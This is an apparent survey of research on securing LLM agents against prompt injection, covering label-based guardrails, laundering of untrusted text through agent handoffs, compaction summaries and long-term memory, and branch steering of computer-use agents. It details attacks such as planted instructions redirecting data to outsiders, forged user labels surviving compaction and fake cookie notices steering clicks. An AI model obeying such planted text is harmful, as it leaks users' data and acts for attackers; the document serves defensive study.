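Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and nearly twice as many as CaMeL with them. Much of this advantage could come from more permissive rules, since Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and its plans can endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, its lead over CaMeL on MiMo-v2.5 shrinks to 17 points. That lead could be due to chance, because with only 16 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more.

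The attack results are also little help in judging the proof's value, because CaMeL's advance planning stopped nearly all of these attacks even without any policy. The proof matters more for attacks outside the benchmark.

### Putting the rules into a language's types

LLMbda is a new language that no model has seen in training. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead uses Haskell, an established language with a strict type system. A Haskell type describes what kind of value an expression produces and which side effects it may have, such as writing a file. In the paper's system, Elba, the agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and the type checker rejects any program that breaks the rules before any of it runs.

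One example is an agent that compiles a bibliography using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer creates a type called "Trusted" and lets only the DBLP lookup function produce values of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only "Trusted" values. The agent can sort and filter entries as it likes, but if it makes up an entry, the program fails the type check. In a test on 100 topics, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while Elba made no such errors in 925.

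Elba uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for information-flow control. LIO gives a running computation a current label, which works much like the label of the history in basic FIDES. Types ensure that the agent can act only through LIO, but the label checks happen at run time.

LIO can also run part of a program separately and return a labelled result without raising the main program's label. This reproduces the dual-model pattern, except that a subagent that has read an outsider's e-mail can still use tools, provided its label permits each call. Untrusted text can therefore add steps to what the agent does, so Elba gives up strict control-flow integrity and relies on the labels to make those steps harmless.

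Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, whatever code the model writes. The proof does not create new guarantees. Its guarantees for labels depend on earlier proofs about LIO, a correct type checker, and the use of Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language without certain loopholes. Unlike LLMbda, Elba has no computer-checked proof of the complete system.

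In AgentDojo's Slack suite, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 user tasks with policies on, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, Elba completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all of the benchmark's attacks even without policies, so the ordinary attack test could not show whether the labels worked.

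Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated successful injections. Whenever a subagent received planted text, they removed its real task and gave it only that text. Without policies, 16% to 42% of these attacks achieved their goal. With policies, none of 2,940 did, after the researchers discounted 29 runs in which the agent opened a fixed web address without leaking anything. This is better evidence for label checks than most attack tests provide, because the result does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is, but it covers only the five injected goals in the suite. The policies also cut the share of tasks completed in this test from 67–76% to 40–48%.

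### What every proof takes for granted

None of these theorems can establish that an agent is safe in a particular office or bank. They all depend on facts about the deployment that somebody has to check separately:

- The initial labels are correct. If a connector marks an outsider's file as trusted, every later calculation preserves the mistake. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an e-mail from its sender and recipients, but they note that people may have shared it more widely.
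- Every action goes through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. Zhou and colleagues describe a fault in Claude Code, reported in March 2026, that matched only the first part of a compound command against the list of forbidden commands. The list was right, but the rest of the command went unchecked.
- The descriptions of tools are sound. The rules in FIDES need to know which stored data each tool may read and write. If a tool also copies its input to a shared log and its description omits this, the log gets no label.
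- The policy expresses what the user wants. A proof can show that only trusted data chose the recipient of a payment. It cannot show that the user meant to pay that recipient.

The proofs differ in how much they assume about the planning model. FIDES treats it as trusted. LLMbda's theorem holds for plans without endorsement even if an attacker controls the model completely, because the tools still check every label. If a plan may contain endorsements, the integrity of the result depends on the model's judgement.

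### What no guardrail can decide exactly

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a limit on guardrails that judge a model's output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output breaks it. For a model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

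The main step of the proof shows that an exact guard would let an algorithm decide whether any given text is forbidden. The algorithm would search through all prompts and random choices until the model produces the text, then run the guard. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, and an exact guard's verdict is always right. So if no algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids, no exact guard can exist.

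An algorithm can check whether text contains a banned phrase, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever perform a harmful action. Such an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. When a policy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly classify every output, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

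The result is more favourable to guardrails that check actions as they happen. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. It only needs to recognise the next step, not predict what the program will do. Such a monitor could enforce a rule against e-mailing strangers after reading a salary file. To enforce a rule against sending misleading summaries, it would have to judge the text itself, and the original difficulty can return.

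Amer and colleagues caution that the theorem counts possible texts and gives no minimum for how often a guard will be wrong in use. For any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. Real models also have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite and an exact guard exists in principle, although it may be impractical to build. The theorem does not cover prompt injection, because its result on harmful messages assumes an idealised reader who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. An agent that sometimes obeys a planted instruction does not meet that assumption.

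They also caution that a policy can be enforced exactly and still be wrong, because blocking a message that should be allowed can do harm. If the Project X assistant enforced a rule against writing to clients after reading outsiders' e-mails, the client would never hear that the project was late.

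## How does untrusted content acquire a trusted label?

A rule against writing to strangers only works if data from strangers is labeled correctly. Suppose the Project X assistant reads an e-mail in which an outsider claims that the manager has a new address. The system labels the e-mail as untrusted, so the guardrail would block the assistant from taking a recipient from it. But the assistant also saves the new address in a note, and the software stores the note with the user's own preferences, which are labeled as trusted. A week later, the guardrail allows the assistant to send the summary to the outsider because the note has the wrong label.

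Laundering happens when untrusted content loses its label and the system later treats it as trusted. Santos-Grueiro uses the term "authority laundering" for when a value that should only serve as evidence gains the power to choose, approve or trigger an action. Ordinary software does the relabelling, so the attacker doesn't have to forge a label. Laundering usually happens when data leaves the part of the system that tracks it and comes back in another form, such as a message from another agent, a summary or a memory.

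### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, which sets its plan before reading untrusted text. An orchestrator divided up the user's request, a second agent queried a database, and a third sent notifications. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside e-mail address.

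The first two agents followed the same plans as without the attack, since their planning models never saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into the sentence instructing the notification agent. A child agent treats its parent as its user, so the notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request. It planned to send one message to Julie and another to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

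They also prove that securing each agent separately does not, in general, secure the team. The proof covers teams arranged as a tree, where every agent except the top one has a single parent. It assumes that a user can ask any agent to use one tool and then another whose input depends on the first result. Take an agent in such a team that has a tool returning untrusted data:

- If the agent has a child, some request makes it read the data and write an instruction for the child that depends on it.
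- If the agent has a parent, some request makes the parent call the agent, receive the data, and call the agent again with an instruction that depends on it.

Either way, an agent makes its plan from untrusted data, so the team as a whole lacks control-flow integrity. The proof shows that some request exposes every such team, but it doesn't show how often ordinary requests do.

Multi-CaMeL, the proposed repair, splits each call between agents into an instruction field, which the child agent's planning model reads, and a data field, which the child's plan can use by name but its planning model never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the data's labels attached as the data passes between agents. In the example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send Julie the attached content, and the summary would go in the data field.

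Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the repair on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without a defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL individually, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, five on GPT-4.1 and four on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all through boundary laundering.

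A drop from nine successes to none is weak statistical evidence that the repair works. The stronger argument is that the interpreter blocks the route whatever the planted text contains. The 0.2% may also understate the danger of securing each agent only individually, because the attacks come from a benchmark designed for single agents. An attacker who targeted the boundary between agents could succeed more often.

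For a team that already uses CaMeL, the repair lowers task completion only slightly. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered it by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than individual CaMeL did. For the two strongest models, the additional loss was 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking of skipped branches, so an instruction could depend on untrusted data without the interpreter detecting it. It also doesn't cover agents that communicate as equals or through a shared store, where there may be no parent's call to check. Santos-Grueiro's CXI has a rule for the recipient in such cases. An agent may copy a line from an error log into a comment, but the line stays untrusted. If another agent or bot reads the comment, it must treat the line as text an attacker could have written.

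### When an agent shortens its own history

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running coding agent has to summarise its conversation, discard the original and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In October, Dabirsiaghi tested whether the summaries preserve who said what (*Compaction Laundering*, 2026).

Before compaction, the software stores each message with a role, such as user or tool. Some products pass the messages to the summarising model in that form. Others join them into one text and mark each speaker with a written label. If a web page in that text contains a line that begins with an imitation of the user's label, the summariser cannot distinguish the line from the user's own words. Even a summariser working correctly will then record it among the user's instructions. The software then discards the page, which was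 the only evidence of the line's origin.

Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in histories for nine products and ran each product's summarising prompt on three models.

| Product | Form of the history | Summaries that credited the approval to the user |
|---|---|---|
| pi | One text with written labels | 15 of 15 |
| opencode | One text with written labels | 15 of 15 |
| Aider | One text with written labels | 15 of 15 |
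| OpenHands | One text with written labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | One text with written labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Separate messages with roles | 0 of 15 each |

In the products that keep roles, the planted words often survived in the summary but were attributed to a document. A separate test on pi confirmed that the imitation label caused planted text to be credited to the user. This happened to 87% of planted texts with the label and 6% of the same texts without it.

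An agent does not always act on a false approval in the summary. When Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple agent, it ran the attacker's command in five of five runs after a history of about 26,000 tokens, but in only two of five after 263,000 tokens. A genuine approval from the user produced the same counts, which suggests that the agent refused because of the command itself and did not detect that the approval was false. In live sessions with pi, the attack worked in three of six, and the command never ran in five sessions without the planted line. Sometimes the agent's earlier objections survived compaction and kept it from running the command. An attempt to steal credentials never worked, even when the summary contained the approval.

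A false prohibition can also do damage. In another test, planted text led the agent to treat a file as off limits on the user's orders, and 92% of its plans avoided the file. The figure was 98% when the user really gave that instruction and 6% when there was no instruction. An agent that skips a file in a security review makes no forbidden call, so a guardrail on actions has nothing to block.

The exposure of metadata guardrails would depend on where they get the user's request, though Dabirsiaghi did not test them. CapLite permits only recipients that the request states. If it received a compacted history instead of the original request, a planted line could supply a permitted recipient. FIDES's rules for combining labels would prevent this by marking the whole summary as untrusted if the history contained even one untrusted page, but every later action that needs a trusted history would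 then fail. Storing the user's own messages separately and unsummarised would avoid both problems.

The simplest remedies are to keep messages separate, as four of the products already do, or to neutralise imitation labels before joining the text. Dabirsiaghi also tested a check on the finished summary. Code compares each claim credited to the user with the user's stored messages and with the untrusted text, and removes the credit if the claim more closely resembles the untrusted text. This caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly removed the credit from 2% of legitimate ones. A stricter version that required an exact match removed the credit from 72% to 100% of legitimate claims, because good summaries paraphrase. Adding a warning about injections to the summariser's prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of the laundering.

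The 77% is probably optimistic, since no attacker had tried to imitate the user's wording. Over five rounds of compaction in 54 test histories, every planted claim that entered the first summary stayed in all the later ones.

### When a remark becomes a memory

Many agents also keep a long-term memory, in which a model records facts and preferences for later sessions. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a web page that recommends resuming a particular workflow whenever the user sets up a monitor. The memory-writing model records the workflow as the user's own. The new wording contains nothing that a filter for injected instructions would flag.

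Such memories can accumulate without causing visible harm. In one test based on AgentDojo, where Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, only 8.3% of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or an established procedure. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, 49% of the attacks succeeded.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) studies this kind of rewriting and two other routes. In one, a trusted tool returns content that an attacker controls, and the system labels the content by the tool it came from. In the other, an attacker plants several entries that agree with each other, so that a false claim appears well supported.

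Louck compared five ways of deciding whether a memory may justify a consequential action, using eight models. The laundering column averages the three routes.

| Basis for the decision | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 84% | 68% |
| How trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Links to the entries a memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
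| Labels within one session, with stored memory assumed clean | 84% | 68% |
| Recorded origin (Louck's TMA-NM) | 0% | 0% |

The fourth row represents CaMeL and FIDES, but its failure comes from assuming that stored memory is clean. *SPA*, which stores labels along with results, does not make that assumption. Louck wrote all five decision rules, so the table is more informative about the kinds of evidence they use than about particular products.

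Links between memory entries fail to trace content back to an attacker when rewriting removes the link, or when a trusted tool returns the attacker's value and the link leads only to the tool. A stricter check that rejected any memory without a conclusive link to a trusted source stopped attacks that used rewriting. It still allowed 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool, and it blocked every legitimate action whose links were inconclusive.

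### Limiting a memory to the authority of its source

The defences that Louck and Xu, Xiao and colleagues published in June and July 2026 share a principle: rewriting may preserve information but must not increase its authority. In PPMF, the July system, a claim *q* in a memory must satisfy

auth(*q*) ≤ min auth(*oᵢ*), taken over every source *oᵢ* that supports *q*.

If a memory combines the user's message with a web page, any claim based on the page has only the page's authority. The platform records the source of each piece of content according to the channel it came through, and the model that writes the memory cannot change that record.

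PPMF then compares a memory's authority with the risk of the action it supports. Memories from outside sources may support reading. Navigation requires a memory from the user's history, and purchases, messages and password changes require one the user has confirmed. If several memories could have supplied an argument, PPMF uses the authority of the least trusted one.

TMA-NM works in a similar way and also covers tools. A tool's output inherits the label of its least trusted input, so passing an outsider's text through a trusted converter does not make it trusted. But this rule doesn't cover attacker data already stored in the tool. For example, if an outsider has entered an account number in a company registry and a trusted query retrieves it, TMA-NM would label the answer as trusted. Louck acknowledges that a compromised trusted tool can make untrusted values appear trusted.

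Louck checked the design with TLA+, a language for describing systems so that a program can search all their possible states. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions. With authority tied to origin, none of its 3,270 reachable states broke the security rule. With authority tied to content or links, the checker found a three-step attack in which untrusted text enters memory and the agent paraphrases it, then acts on it. Another machine check showed that no single step in the model can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Louck extends this result to any number of memories and sessions with a pen-and-paper argument. Xu, Xiao and colleagues give only a proof sketch for PPMF.

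In the tests, no attack succeeded against either system when the platform's records were correct. When Xu, Xiao and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they lowered 10% of the risk ratings, 11.2% succeeded. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81.4%.

Both papers report little or no loss of utility, but this depends on which actions they count. In PPMF's tests, the user had already confirmed the legitimate actions. TMA-NM approved every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported, but none that rested only on an untrusted source, so the user would have to confirm those. Neither paper measures how many confirmation requests a user would receive in an ordinary week.

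A source limit can also make an agent's beliefs less accurate. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that stores probabilities for the possible values of a fact. Each new report's reliability, *r*, is the lower of two scores, one for its channel and one for how confident it sounds, so the channel score limits *r* even when the wording is confident.

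When a fact has two candidate values, a report supporting one multiplies that value's odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). A web page with *r* = 0.2 multiplies the odds by a quarter, so each repetition makes the page's claim less believable. In simulation, 50 planted reports never overturned a belief based on four trusted ones. When Nous used only the confidence score, a boldly worded false claim received a score of 0.96, which multiplies the odds by 24, and the attack always succeeded.

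If Nous divides the remaining probability among all the alternatives, as Singh describes, repetition starts to help the attacker once *r* exceeds 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of candidate values. The limit of 0.2 would then stop working if the attacker could raise *n* above five.

Limiting trust in a channel also makes true corrections sent through it less effective. When Singh sent them through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%. Sending false reports through a trusted tool restored the attack's 100% success rate, unless the tool's output kept the low trust level of its original source. Singh simulated this source tracking but did not build it.

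### Who may raise a label

An agent sometimes has to act on correct information from an outsider, and endorsement lets it do so. Whether an endorsement is safe depends on who makes it and on what evidence.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, apply an older principle called robust endorsement, under which the value awaiting approval must not influence the standard it has to meet. Their system, SA-CUA, controls a computer through its screen. In one example, the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds a name in a forum post. Asking a second model whether the name is right would not be robust, because an attacker could choose a name that argues for itself. SA-CUA uses two steps instead:

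1. A component that has not seen the name works out what to expect, using only trusted sources such as the planning model's own knowledge or the user's list of contacts. The expectation can be a single value, a set of values or a pattern.
2. Ordinary code checks whether the name matches. If it does, the name becomes trusted and the planning model may read it.

An attacker can make this check fail but cannot get an arbitrary value through. But if the check accepts any value from a set or any value that matches a pattern, the attacker can choose among those values, so a loose pattern offers little protection.

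With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA completed 86.2% of one set of attacked tasks, and a version of CaMeL for computer use completed 18.5%. No attack succeeded against SA-CUA. Endorsement accounts for only part of the difference, because SA-CUA also gives its planner the trusted parts of the screen, while the CaMeL version gives its planner none of the screen.

When trusted code in CXI releases a value for a single field, the release records the value's source and the code that checked it. In LLMbda, the language of Garby and colleagues, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to make it.

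Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, give the decision to the user, a language model or both. Their memory system shows the reviewer the exact value, the user's original instruction and the source. Two theorems, which they checked in the proof language Lean, describe what follows:

- Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user endorsed, character for character, for that tool.
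- If two runs differ only in hidden untrusted content, and everything on the confirmation display is the same, the agent behaves in the same way in both.

The theorems assume that the source labels are correct and the display is faithful. They treat every approval as valid, so their guarantees don't cover a user who approves the wrong address.

An endorsement in PerMIT also covers more than the user may realise. It has no expiry date and isn't tied to a task, a purpose or the other arguments of the call. If the user approves a supplier's address for one e-mail, the agent may later send something else to that address. TMA-NM ties each approval to one action, including the tool, the value and the amount, and the approval expires after use. An old approval therefore cannot authorise a new payment, but the user has to answer more requests.

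Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted memories take effect in a later session. With a language model as the reviewer, no attack succeeded on any of four agent models. When the system approved every request automatically, 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop.

### When independent sources share a mistake

If at least two independent trusted sources confirm a value, TMA-NM can also raise its label without asking the user. Louck counts sources as independent only if they have separate identities, belong to separate organisations or administrative domains, and do not draw on the same data. A company's supplier registry and its bank could qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not.

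Louck tested the rule by letting an attacker control some of the trusted sources.

| Sources under the attacker's control | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded when the system only counted sources | Attacks that succeeded when it also compared domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two, in the same domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two, independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

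Comparing domains helps only if the records show when domains share a source. Suppose the registry and the bank's payee list both take a supplier's account number from the same emailed form. An outsider who falsifies the form gets two confirmations without breaking into either system. Louck lists such hidden dependencies as a remaining risk.

PerMIT's shared memory raises the same problem on a larger scale. Once *N* members of a community have endorsed an entry for a tool, other members can use it without checking it themselves. If the attacker controls *f* of the endorsers, the probability that all the honest ones miss a harmful entry is at most

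(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*),

where *q* is the lowest probability that an honest reviewer catches the entry after earlier reviewers have missed it. Suppose ten honest reviewers each catch 80% of harmful entries. If their mistakes are independent, all ten miss an entry about once in ten million times. If they always make the same mistakes, they miss it 20% of the time, and adding more reviewers changes nothing.

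The full bound has a second term for disputed entries, which a panel of 31 reviewers rules on. A larger *N* does not reduce this term. In simulations, correlated mistakes made harmful entries more likely to gain approval and the community more likely to throw out useful ones.

Jiang and colleagues also let communities of up to 90 agents build shared knowledge for a customer-service benchmark. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct injections, and the communities approved none of them. But each community used a single model family to write, check and review its entries, so its reviewers probably shared many blind spots. Nobody had adapted the injections to exploit those blind spots. The researchers recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

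## What can an attacker change without breaking a rule?

Even if every label is correct, no text loses its label, and every tool call goes through the check, the outsider who e-mails the Project X user still has some influence. The e-mail may determine whether a condition in the agent's plan is met, supply a date, or put a false claim into the summary that the manager reads. Each of these is a permitted channel, a route by which untrusted data affects the outcome without breaking any rule. Narrowing such a channel usually means giving up some tasks or asking the user more questions.

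### Choosing among the branches of a plan

CaMeL stops an attacker from adding steps to a plan but not from influencing which branch the agent takes. On AgentDojo this gives the attacker few options, because CaMeL's plans there average only 3.7 branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) reports many more in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The planner never sees the screen, so its plan has to cover whatever might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. Plans in the study averaged 39.7 branches, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

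At each of these branches, a quarantined model describes the screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with the plan's prediction and returns yes or no, and ordinary code then follows the matching branch. Anyone who controls part of the screen can therefore try to change the result. In one of the study's attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's site, even though it has carried out only steps in its plan. Foerster and colleagues named this kind of attack "branch steering".

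A policy for an e-mail tool can check the recipient, but a click consists only of coordinates, and the same click might close a notice or confirm a bank transfer. Foerster and colleagues concluded that defences for agents that click would have to be probabilistic, and they tested two. One compared the model's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught a false notice in static Google advertisements but not in HTML5 ones, where the advertiser controls more of the code. The other used independent models for a second opinion. It could not reliably separate false cookie notices from real ones without rejecting legitimate actions, and manipulated images got past it even at a strict setting. It also raised token use from about 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an undefended agent.

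A fixed plan still limits what an attacker can gain. Nearly every browsing plan handles cookie notices, and an attacker can exploit that step with one wrong answer. But to misdirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to predict a plan written for that task and coordinate several false answers.

### How COBRA limits each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built STEER-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medicine dosages. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against a dual-model agent that planned in advance. Advance planning makes little difference because the attacker asks only for what the plan already contains.

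Their defence, COBRA, keeps the branches and limits beforehand what each one may do. It checks the web request that a click sets off instead of the click itself, which makes a deterministic rule possible after all. A run goes like this:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from approved descriptions of the sites and tools involved.
2. Code extracts the branches. The planner, which still has not seen the screen, assigns each branch its permitted destinations, operations and values.
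3. During the run, a quarantined vision model reports what it sees in a fixed format, such as a price. Code evaluates the condition and activates the limits of the chosen branch, in addition to those of any branch that encloses it. When the run leaves the branch, its permissions lapse.
4. Two proxies, programs through which outgoing traffic passes, compare every web request and every MCP call with the active limits.

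If the active limit permits a payment of $40, for example, the proxy blocks a request that carries $80 in the same field.

STEER-Bench tests some tasks under several attacks, and none of its 199 attack runs succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the component that a group of attacks targeted, between 55% and 100% of the attacks in that group succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of the dual-model agent's utility when there was no attack, and it blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 runs.

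The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action violates the limits in force at that moment, so the zero mainly shows that the proxies enforce those limits. It is weaker evidence about harm that stays within a limit the planner set too loosely. The attackers in STEER-Bench also could not adapt to the committed plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who can roughly predict it.

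COBRA also does not fully meet the paper's definition of data-flow integrity, which forbids untrusted data from influencing which branch runs. A false price on the screen can still select a branch if the value satisfies the plan's constraints. COBRA then restricts the branch to actions the planner allowed, but those may include a purchase the user would not have made.

### What COBRA needs to know in advance

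COBRA needs a sitemap to distinguish posting a comment from changing an account on the same site. The sitemap lists the site's operations, with the address and fields each one uses. The user must approve the sitemap, and COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of it so that any later change requires a new approval. Without a sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which hosts the agent contacts.

Five of the attacks in WASP, an existing benchmark of web attacks, tried to reach another domain, and COBRA blocked them with or without a sitemap. Another 14 used an unauthorised operation on a host the agent was already allowed to access. All 14 succeeded without a sitemap, and none succeeded with one.

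Few websites publish such lists. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program, MESA, that crawls a site and drafts one. Its unedited drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. Somebody still has to review each draft and keep it up to date, and nobody can set a limit on a field that the draft omits.

COBRA also needs the critical values, so before the run starts it asks the user for any that the request neither states nor names a source for. Some values never reach the proxies. For example, a shop's checkout request may contain only item numbers. COBRA would then have to read the total from the screen, where it may pick up a price from an advertisement or a review instead. E-mail sent through a desktop program and files written directly to disk also bypass both proxies.

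The 97% figure understates the loss in task completion because it compares COBRA with another agent that plans without seeing the screen. On 361 general computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, an ordinary agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model in both roles completed 38.8%. With Kimi K2.5, completion fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. COBRA improved on a small screen-reading model, from 23.5% to 36.8%, but it used GPT-5 as its planner. None of these websites had a sitemap, so COBRA could restrict only the hosts the agents contacted, yet completion still fell with Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5.

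### How much a restricted answer can carry

A planner can also limit untrusted data by accepting only short answers of a fixed type. FIDES builds this into its labels. Each label gains a type, and Costa and colleagues order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A "bool" is a yes-or-no answer, an "enum" is a choice from a fixed list, and a "string" is free text. A policy can refuse an untrusted string but accept an untrusted bool.

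An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. For several answers, the numbers of possible values multiply, so the bits add up:

log₂(*n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ) = log₂ *n*₁ + log₂ *n*₂ + … + log₂ *n*ₖ

| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Two such scores | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 bits |
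| A six-digit code | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

The same arithmetic limits how much an attacker can leak. Suppose a mailbox contains a random six-digit security code, the agent's visible behaviour depends on ten yes-or-no answers about the mailbox, and an injection controls how the quarantined model answers. Those ten answers can narrow the million possible codes to about 977, and twenty would be enough to convey the whole code.

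The bound therefore holds only for answers that are counted. An agent that reveals one bit every morning can leak the code in 20 days, much as CaMeL's retry loop can release a secret bit by bit. FIDES's type labels do not count answers. Joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, so the join of ten untrusted bools is still an untrusted bool, even though together they may carry ten bits. A policy that accepts bools would need a separate counter to limit the total number of bits.

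Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents around this idea. Their quarantined model may pass on only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In a shopping agent, it turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. An instruction hidden in a review therefore never reaches the model that clicks "buy". If the quarantined model handles reviews one at a time, a planted review can inflate only its own two scores. No injection succeeded against three agents built this way.

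These types keep out instructions but not necessarily harmful values. An unrestricted integer can contain an account number, which is enough to redirect a payment. The scores from 0 to 10 are much safer because their range is narrow and the agent uses them only to compare products. Jacob and colleagues exclude false or misleading input from their threat model, so they do not count a well-written fake review that earns a 10 as an attack.

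### When one bit is enough

Capacity measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, not how bad they are. If the plan has *n* branches and wrongly taking branch *i* would cost the user *L*ᵢ, an attacker who controls the choice can cause a loss of

max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₙ).

The number of branches does not limit this loss, because a bit's value to an attacker depends on what it decides. A bit that decides whether to send a payment may be worth the whole payment, whereas one that decides whether to archive an e-mail is worth little.

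Costa and colleagues explain FIDES with an example that also shows the problem. A user asks the agent to check the reviews and ratings of a Paris hotel and to reserve four nights if its rating is above 4. The planning model queries the quarantined model about whether the rating is high enough, reads the single word "true" and makes the reservation. A reviewer whose text hijacks the quarantined model could get the booking by making it answer "true". The policy in their AgentDojo tests requires a trusted history for hotel reservations, so it should block the booking once the planner has read the answer. A policy that exempts yes-or-no answers would allow it. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of those tests, so their results do not show how much utility the exemption would add or how attackers would use it.

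A better source for the decisive fact can help. If the hotel site calculates an average rating, the agent can compare that number with 4 in ordinary code and leave the reviews out of the decision. A new review with score *s* changes an average *r* over *m* reviews by

(*s* − *r*) / (*m* + 1).

If 99 reviews average 3.9, one more five-star review raises the average only to 3.911, so the agent does not book. A reviewer would need to post many fake ratings to change the outcome, while one text might have been enough to fool the quarantined model.

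Many tasks have no such number. The agent can then ask the user before any branch that is costly or hard to undo, but the user has to answer even when nobody is attacking. Narrow types also require a developer to decide in advance which facts the planner will need. In the hotel example, a planner that receives only "true" gets no warning that the reviews mention building work during the user's stay.

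### Harm inside permitted content

Most of these guardrails allow untrusted text in the body of a message, because otherwise the agent could not summarise an outsider's e-mail. CapLite also allows untrusted dates and times. The false claim about a Project X milestone can therefore still reach the manager.

COBRA has the same limit. Two further attacks in WASP produced requests that matched what the user had authorised except in the free text. A proxy can check where a comment goes, but it has no rule for detecting an offensive one.

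Prompted by an AgentDojo attack that makes the agent recommend a particular hotel, Costa and colleagues considered a stricter policy for such cases, which would allow only text from trusted sources. This would stop the attack, but they expect it to reduce utility significantly, since reviews come from strangers. Instead, the text keeps its untrusted label, and an interface could show that label to the user. This loses little utility, but the user must decide whether an untrusted sentence is true.

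False facts can do more lasting damage in an agent's memory. In Karunanidhi's August study, false memories that contained no instructions got past content screening and cut accuracy by almost two-thirds. The attack was very simple. A model wrote the false statements in one pass, without testing them against the memory store or revising them, yet a false memory ranked first for every question when the store ignored trust labels.

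The screening's fixed rules raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless sentences containing words that often appear in injections, compared with 42.8% for two widely used classifiers, so the screening was not especially weak. But it could catch a false fact only by checking it against the true one, and if the true fact were already available, the user would not need the memory.

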